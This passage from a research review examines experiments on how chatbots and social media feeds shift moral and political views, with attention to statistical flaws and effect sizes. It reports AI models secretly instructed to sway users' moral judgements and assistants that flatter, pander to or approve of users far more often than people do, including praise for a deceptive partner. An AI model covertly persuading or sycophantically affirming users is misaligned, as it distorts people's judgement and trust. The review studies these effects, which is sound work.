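Suppose she rejects the harm in 90 per cent of the dilemmas where both principles forbid it and in 50 per cent of those where they conflict. Then U = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and D = 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. If both rejection rates rose by 10 points, U would stay at 0.40 and D would rise to 1, because she would be more reluctant to approve harm whatever its consequences. D cannot be calculated for someone who rejects harm only when it makes things worse overall, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such participant here and four in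 a second experiment.

According to Ludwig and colleagues, U mainly measures a tendency to seek the best overall outcome. D is harder to interpret because it may reflect an emotional aversion to harmful acts as well as a belief in moral rules. A rise in a person's D therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have adopted a rule-based philosophy.

The table shows the average scores, which the researchers appear to have standardised so that one unit is about one SD.

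| Chatbot argued from | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deontological (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | Utilitarian (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Deontological (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Utilitarian (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and had no statistically clear effect on the other score. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. These large gaps combine the effects of two chatbots pushing in different directions. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, or about three-fifths and three-quarters of their original size.

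Lyu and colleagues describe this decay as slight, which seems to understate it for the deontological gap. They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer, because only the fall in deontological scores was statistically significant. But the two falls were similar, at 0.23 and 0.16 units, and the researchers do not report testing the difference between them.

The two groups moved apart, but people within each group did not become more alike. Among those who talked to the rule-based chatbot, the standard deviation of deontological scores was 0.87 before the conversations, 0.84 just after and 0.94 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the other chatbot, the standard deviation of utilitarian scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and then to 1.05. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the chatbot's position, as Ana and Ben did, the spread should have shrunk. Perhaps the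 chatbots persuaded some people on most dilemmas and others on hardly any.

### From dilemmas to policies

The follow-up used the same dilemmas that participants had already discussed with a chatbot. Some participants may have remembered their earlier verdicts and repeated them, in which case the experiment measured the lasting effect of 20 pieces of advice. To show that people's general moral inclinations have changed, researchers need to test them on dilemmas they have had no advice about.

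The second experiment partly addressed this. In it, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or answered them alone. Compared with people who answered alone, those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The consequence-based chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and barely affected deontological ones.

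Everyone then rated 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, none of which the chatbots had discussed. These included abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Participants rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it, both on seven-point scales.

Lyu and colleagues calculated indirect effects from the ratings. An indirect effect multiplies how much the chatbot changed a moral score by how much opinion of the policy changes with each unit of that score among people in the same group. The rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.63 units, and its indirect effect on agreement with abortion freedom was −0.52 points. This implies that, other things being equal, people who scored one unit higher agreed with the policy about 0.8 points less. The rule-based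 chatbot's indirect effects were significantly negative for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for willingness to vote for all 11, though several only just reached significance. The consequence-based chatbot had no significant indirect effects through utilitarian scores.

The researchers had predicted this difference. People who think in terms of rules tend to see causing harm as worse than allowing it, so they may resist any new policy that could violate a moral value. People who weigh consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

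An indirect effect combines two estimates, and random assignment supports only the first, the chatbot's effect on responses to the dilemmas. The second is a correlation between those responses and policy support. People who reject most of the harmful acts in the dilemmas may oppose new policies for another reason, such as a general reluctance to say yes. The paper's main text does not report whether people who talked to the rule-based chatbot supported the policies less than the control group did. They may not have, because the chatbot also lowered their utilitarian scores, which could have affected their policy opinions differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can change people's verdicts on dilemmas it discusses, but weak evidence that this changes their views on policy.

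All 11 policies were also new proposals. Presenting half of them as existing policies facing repeal, as in the wind turbine test, would have let the researchers distinguish a preference for the status quo from a habit of saying no. They asked about the policies only once, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect on those views lasted.

### A chatbot that pushed towards the middle

The Hong Kong experiment used less extreme cases. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and others, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

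For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the offender. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot raised more serious considerations, such as irreversible harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the four control acts, a different chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

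| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter row has fewer people because many participants rated none of the acts low enough for the chatbot to push them up.

The chatbot had little effect on how much punishment participants thought each offender deserved. There was a small overall effect just after the conversations, but it was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings were significantly above their starting level only at the follow-up. Its arguments for leniency had no clear effect at any point. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment. But someone who really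 came to see an act as less wrong would usually want to punish it less, so this result counts against their conclusion that the chatbot changed people's core moral values.

People found the persuasive and the neutral chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but a person can notice that a chatbot keeps making excuses for a corrupt manager and still find it pleasant to talk to. The researchers could have asked participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

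### Regression to the mean

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a woman usually rates an act at 6, but her answer varies between 5 and 7 with her mood. If she says 7 one time, her next answer will probably be lower even if she doesn't talk to a chatbot.

Regression to the mean can look like social influence. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces and rate them again half an hour later. After each first rating, the computer generated a group rating but did not display it. A standard analysis still showed that the students had moved towards the group's ratings. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared faces that had received similar first ratings.

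Influence and regression toward the mean can also occur together. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) reports a similar experiment with 54 students, only half of whom were shown the group's ratings. Students' ratings moved towards the group's in both halves, but significantly further in the half that saw the group's ratings. A fair test therefore needs control ratings that start at the same level as the ratings the researchers try to change.

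The main analysis in Hong Kong did not have them. The control ratings began at an average of about 5.6, near the middle, so high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would mostly have cancelled out. The overall index of persuasion has the same flaw. For acts that the persuasive chatbot discussed, a move in the direction it argued for counted as positive, whereas for control acts a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative. If a person's ratings of 3 and 7 drifted to 4 and 6 by chance, the average index would be 0.24 for acts in the persuasion condition but only 0.10 for control acts.

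Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in a supplement, where they split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Just after the conversations, neither set had moved significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved in the intended direction. This is good evidence against regression as an explanation for the immediate effect, although the difference for lenient arguments only just reached significance.

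The supplement's evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this stability as evidence that persuasion lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the difference between the two groups of ratings must have shrunk. The supplement compares the second ratings with the third, whereas a test of persistence would compare the first with the third. For acts that people had at first rated leniently, the changes in the persuaded and control ratings over the two weeks did not differ significantly.

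Regression could also explain why the average changes grew slightly after the conversations. People who rate an act twice within a few minutes probably remember their first answer and stay close to it. Two weeks later, many will have forgotten it, so their ratings can vary more by chance.

### Checking the effect sizes

Teng and colleagues report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, with d rising from 1.58 to 2.27 for stricter judgements. These figures do not match their test results. When researchers compare the same people under two conditions, d is the t statistic (the average difference divided by its margin of uncertainty) divided by the square root of the number of people. For the overall index, the paper reports that d rose from 0.18 to 0.41. But t was 3.514 with 51 people just after the conversations and 2.081 with 45 people two weeks later, which means d fell from 0.49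 to 0.31.

In several places, the figure reported as d seems to be the standard deviation of people's changes, which is the divisor in d. If so, d for stricter judgements fell from 0.79 to 0.65, and d for lenient judgements among the same 26 people went from 0.54 to 0.51. These corrected values agree with the paper's significance levels. The effects are respectable but did not grow, and regression to the mean may account for part of the two-week figures.

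### How quickly other persuasion fades

Other experiments with chatbots suggest that most changes of opinion fade over weeks or months. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had a chatbot argue for a legal market in kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own views. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group had moved further in favour than the control group (d = 0.42). The gap fell to 0.26 after a week and to about 0.13 after 7 and 18 weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. After 18 weeks, people who had talked to the chatbot were still slightly more favourable than at the start, which Sheen counts as lasting change, but the chatbot may not have caused it, since they no longer differed clearly from the control group.

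Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to no conversation or to one in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights by appealing to values the person had endorsed, such as fairness or loyalty. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. A week later most of the effects were smaller, and none was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for dropout, which was above 55 per cent in both groups.

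Political persuasion has lasted somewhat longer in larger studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. But in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the rise in people's willingness to admit they might be wrong, compared with a control group, had not faded after two weeks.

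In the Cambridge results, well over half of the effect remained after two weeks, which fits a pattern of gradual fading. If changes in moral inclinations fade as changes in political opinions do, little would be left after a year unless later conversations renewed them.

### Expected answers and everyday use

Some of the measured change may not reflect a change in participants' views. A participant who has just heard a chatbot defend moral rules 20 times can guess what the researchers are studying and may give the answer that seems expected, which psychologists call a demand effect. To reduce embarrassment, the Hong Kong team had participants talk to the chatbot in Chinese, and the experimenter told them he or she could not understand it. This would not have stopped participants from guessing the study's purpose.

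Asking again two weeks later, with no chatbot present, reduces but does not remove the pressure to please. All participants saw the same dilemmas or acts as before, and some may have wanted to appear consistent. A better follow-up would present new moral questions in a survey that seemed unrelated to the first. If people still leaned towards the chatbot's principle, neither memory nor a wish to please would easily explain it.

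The chatbots in both experiments also had instructions to argue for a particular principle or verdict. Ordinary assistants usually have no such instructions and often take the user's side. The results therefore show what a developer might achieve by design when people sit down to discuss one moral question after another.

In everyday use, even deliberate persuasion may achieve much less. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot service they had built. For eight weeks, some people had an unmodified chatbot, while others had one with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The secret arguments shifted views by 0.034 SD. At the end, the researchers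 gave some users of the unmodified chatbot a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Basic income may seldom come up naturally, so a chatbot that people regularly consulted about right and wrong would have more opportunities to influence them.

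## Experiments with assistants that take the user's side

Unlike the chatbots in the longer experiments, ordinary assistants often support what the user already thinks, which seems likely to push people who disagree further apart. Two large projects tested parts of this idea in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. In one, an approving assistant left people surer that they were right in a quarrel. In the other, an assistant that favoured each user's side still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

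### How often assistants approve

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They sent the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly in popular Reddit comments. Another model then sorted the answers. Human checkers could not reliably separate implicit approval from neutrality, so the main measure ignores both:

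approval rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals).

The paper's abstract says that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely", which sounds like a relative increase. The underlying counts, in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the paper's title, show that the figure is in percentage points. People's approval rate was 39 per cent, while the models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged about 87. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

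However, the approval rate covers only the minority of answers that took an explicit side. Shares of all answers can also be calculated from the preprint's counts.

| Who answered | Explicitly approved | Explicitly disapproved | Took no explicit side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 1.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 3.9% | 56.7% |

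GPT-4o approved somewhat more often than people did, but the larger difference is that it hardly ever disapproved. If it had disapproved as often as people did, its approval rate would have been about 50 per cent instead of 91 per cent.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole in which the top comment had judged the author to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the author 51 per cent of the time. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The 51 per cent figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than the answers to the advice questions. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned, and a model answering at random would have sided with the author half the time.

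Finally, the models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Their approval rate averaged 47 per cent and ranged from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek's. The researchers had no human answers for comparison.

Users may not recognise a model's approval, because models seldom wrote that a user was "right". In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

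In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with Reddit commenters and experts. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's remark that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." A friend might take the user's side as often as an assistant does. Cheng and her co-authors replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that they had chosen outsiders with no stake in the matter because people often see AI as neutral and objective. They got similar results with judgements from online crowdworkers, but accept that nobody yet knows how people close to the user would compare. Meng's objection limits what can be concluded from the audit about people in general, but it does not affect the experiments that followed.

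### A quarrel of one's own

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post that readers had condemned. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, wrote a message to the other person in the story, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

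In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much the approving reply or assistant changed average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one.

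| Experiment | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor labeling the adviser as human significantly changed the effect on these ratings. In the experiment with labels, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective.

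The messages showed the same pattern. About 75 per cent of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. But the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly restate their ratings.

In the live conversations, the approving assistant mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, far less often than the disapproving assistant. This may help explain the effect, because someone who hears nothing about why a friend was hurt has less reason to apologise.

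These experiments compare approving assistants with disapproving ones, and no participants talked to a neutral assistant or went without one. In the live experiment, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have given 5.2 without any conversation, the disapproving assistant caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also found that ordinary commercial models, given the same conversations, approved about as often as their approving version. The approving assistant was therefore realistic, but the experiments do not show what people would have thought without consulting an assistant.

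The researchers conclude that sycophancy distorts judgement. This is plausible for the imagined quarrels, because outside readers had condemned the people who described them. For the live conversations, however, the researchers sought ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants may have been right to feel justified, and some who felt guilty after talking to the critical assistant may have been misled.

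### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing control group. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each completed ten tasks drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of a $3 payment to send to a stranger. In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision on their own, or after talking to an assistant for about three minutes, or after talking to an assistant instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each person experienced all three conditions, on different tasks and in random order.

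The ordinary assistant favoured the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point that suited the user's leaning than one that did not, and in an average conversation 62 per cent of the points it raised suited that leaning. It also agreed with users and flattered them more than it disagreed with or criticised them.

Even so, the assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a conversation, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 SD apart. The assistant lowered the higher average by 0.11 SD and raised the lower one by 0.10 SD, so the gap shrank by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, because people in the control condition also stated a leaning before they chose.

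With the more sycophantic assistant, 77 per cent of the points supported the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most or all of the convergence, but it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Eight of the tasks raised moral questions, such as how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser when luck may have decided the result. The ordinary assistant's effect did not differ significantly between these and the other tasks. Six of the eight involved real money, so the moral results are not based only on what people said they would do. Most of the moral tasks were about sharing money or paying for a common good, and none asked participants whether they had wronged someone they knew.

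After talking to the ordinary assistant, people with opposite leanings also differed by 0.11 SD less in their estimates of what other participants had chosen. They seem to have treated its answers partly as evidence about other people, so an assistant may affect perceived norms as well as choices.

When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent wrongly predicted that the assistant would make people's choices diverge. Only 10 per cent expected at least as much convergence as occurred. The survey measured either-or tasks by how sure people were of their choice, and on that measure the convergence was 0.13 SD. Respondents also answered questions about sycophancy before making their predictions, which may have made them think more about its dangers.

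### Are other assistants more one-sided?

The ordinary assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. To see whether it was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. They found no significant trend in one-sidedness since 2024.

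This is good evidence about how current assistants first respond to a stranger with a well-defined decision. They may respond differently to someone they have talked with for a long time. Penn State describes research in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user over long conversations. Three-minute conversations with no memory of earlier ones would not show this effect.

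### Do users correct for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with their model of users who expect a slant and correct for it. On this account, the more sycophantic assistant was more slanted than users expected, so they corrected too little and converged less. The model also predicts that people who underestimate the slant will converge less. In the experiment, people who used AI less than once a week did converge less than more frequent users.

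However, the results can be explained without assuming that users corrected for anything. Ana and Ben made no corrections, yet the gap between their views narrowed when an assistant partly agreed with each of them, and stayed the same when it repeated their views back. These were roughly the effects of the ordinary assistant and the more sycophantic one, respectively. More than a third of the ordinary assistant's points went against the user's leaning, which may have been enough to pull people towards the middle.

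The difference between frequent and infrequent users doesn't settle the question either. Frequent users found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 SD, so they may have moved further because they valued the advice more. Researchers could test directly whether people correct for expected flattery by telling a randomly chosen half of participants how one-sided the assistant is. If people do correct for it, the informed half should discount supporting arguments more and end up closer together.

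There is better evidence that the assistant supplied useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, conversations with the ordinary version reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD. Choices also converged more when the assistant mentioned more objective facts, although this is a correlation. They did not converge more when people chatted longer, so extra time to think probably does not explain the result.

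### Political attitudes

The results of three experiments on political opinion were closer to what the specialists expected. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and others, reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effects. The 3,285 participants included fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so if each group became more extreme in its own direction, the two groups moved further apart.

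In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an unmodified version, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

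The unmodified chatbots are the best guide to ordinary use, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann they had no effect on attitudes. The evidence for divergence in politics therefore comes from chatbots instructed to take the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann's own more sycophantic assistant did not cause divergence. Its instructions may have been milder, or people may be more willing to accept one-sided support on gun control than on how to divide $3.

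The third political experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave participants facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with them. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts mainly accounted for changes in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation mainly accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicted convergence better than flattery did. An assistant with a cool, factual manner could therefore still entrench people's views if it chose facts that supported them.

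Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for the theory that users correct for flattery, at least in politics, because people who don't notice a slant won't correct for it. The theory might still hold for financial decisions, where people have less reason to mistake agreement for fairness.

Ordinary assistants may select facts in this way without being told to. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had language models play users with different political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the researchers found consistent evidence that both systems pandered to the ideology each user appeared to have. No people took part, so the study could not test whether pandering changes people's views.

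### Whether users prefer flattery

If people always preferred the more flattering assistant, companies would have a reason to keep making assistants more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving assistant more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

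But people who prefer approval to criticism do not necessarily want unlimited approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than the ordinary one on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

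*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be objective, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no such instructions. On one published test, the objective version agreed with users' stated views 55 per cent of the time, the unmodified version 72 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 90 per cent. Two hundred people, each using one of the four versions, then discussed three policy questions, including a four-day working week.

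Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one. People dislike an assistant that contradicts them, but ordinary assistants may already agree with them about as much as they want, which would also explain the other results. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery and might lose users by removing it. Meng's letter makes the related point that less sycophantic assistants may seem less empathetic.

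In these discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. Those who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in opinion change.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Cheng and her co-authors compared approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares an ordinary assistant with no assistant. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their two assistants with each other, the more flattering one left opposite-leaning people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart. Both projects therefore found that more approval keeps people closer to their own side. Neither establishes whether an ordinary assistant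 makes someone in a quarrel more self-righteous than no assistant would.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Participants in the live conversations said how willing they were to apologise, whereas most of the economic tasks had money at stake. Participants risked nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would not apologise, and they might still do so on seeing the friend again. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Rathje's unmodified chatbots had no effect even on stated attitudes.

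The most important difference may be the subject. People strongly want to think they behaved well in a quarrel, so they may give more weight to support and less to criticism. The assistant can also help less with a quarrel, because it has only one party's account. In the economic tasks, it could work out a probability or mention a cost the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm in matters closer to people's identity.

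An experiment could separate these explanations by recruiting both parties to real, minor conflicts, such as pairs of flatmates who disagree about chores. Researchers would randomly assign each pair to discuss the conflict with an ordinary assistant, an approving one or a critical one, or to discuss pets instead. Each flatmate would talk to the assistant alone, rate how right they were in the conflict, and then decide whether to send the other an actual apology. They would also complete some of the economic tasks with the same type of assistant.

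If the choice of comparison group explains the disagreement, the ordinary assistant should leave flatmates no further apart than the conversation about pets does. If the topic matters, the assistant should push flatmates apart over the chores but bring opposite-leaning people together on the economic tasks. If people only express harsher views than they act on, the ratings should move apart while the number of apologies stays the same.

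## Field experiments on feeds and users' own opinions

Most of the experiments on assistants used conversations that researchers had arranged. Researchers can study feeds in conditions closer to everyday life by changing what people see on platforms they already use, sometimes for months. Nearly all of these feed experiments measured political opinions or feelings about political parties, so they are evidence about moral views only where a question asked people to judge right and wrong.

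### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random sample of users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

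Switching to a chronological feed had a large effect on what people saw. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. They spent much less time on the platforms. Yet over three months, there was no significant change in their political attitudes or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations.

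Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts, which reduced both the political news people saw and their knowledge of the news. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers reduced the content people saw from sources that shared their politics.

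Meta could refuse a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published. They still relied on Meta for data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, explains that Meta wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, which the outside researchers then reviewed.

None of the experiments reported participants' judgements of whether a particular act was right or wrong, although people's positions on political issues often rest partly on such judgements. All of them also took something away from people who were already used to a ranked feed, a limitation that later proved important.

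### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Suppose a woman sees posts in her ranked feed by an activist she has never heard of, and she starts following him. If researchers then switch her to a chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed contains everything from the accounts she follows. Switching the algorithm off might therefore not change her opinions, even if switching it on had.

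For this reason, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and about 3,760 the ranked one. The table shows their answers at the end of the experiment.

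| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of priorities that were Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three answers in a conservative direction. The differences were 4.7 percentage points for policy priorities (such as inflation, immigration and crime), 5.5 points for the Trump investigations and 7.4 points for Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. These figures count all participants by the feed they were assigned, but about 15 per cent said they had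 not mostly kept to it, so the effect on those who did was probably slightly larger.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, and the index moved by only 0.02 SD. About three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of 0.12 SD.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to change. The effects on opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably. If this pattern is real, the parties' supporters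 moved further apart on the issues without feeling any colder towards each other.

The question about the investigations into Trump comes closest to a moral judgement. Participants who called the investigations unacceptable described them, for instance, as contrary to the rule of law or as undermining democracy, thereby judging whether officials had acted legitimately. They could rank inflation above other problems without making such a judgement. The experiment did not ask about everyday conduct, such as whether to report a colleague, so it is weak evidence about moral views in general.

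### The accounts people kept following

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each type of feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed) and more from political activists (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent).

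People who switched to the ranked feed then changed whom they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. Those who switched were particularly likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

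The feed's slant does not fully explain this pattern. Ranking raised the shares of posts from liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts (3.1 and 2.8 points, respectively), but only the conservative activists gained followers. Republicans and independents may have been more receptive to the activists they discovered.

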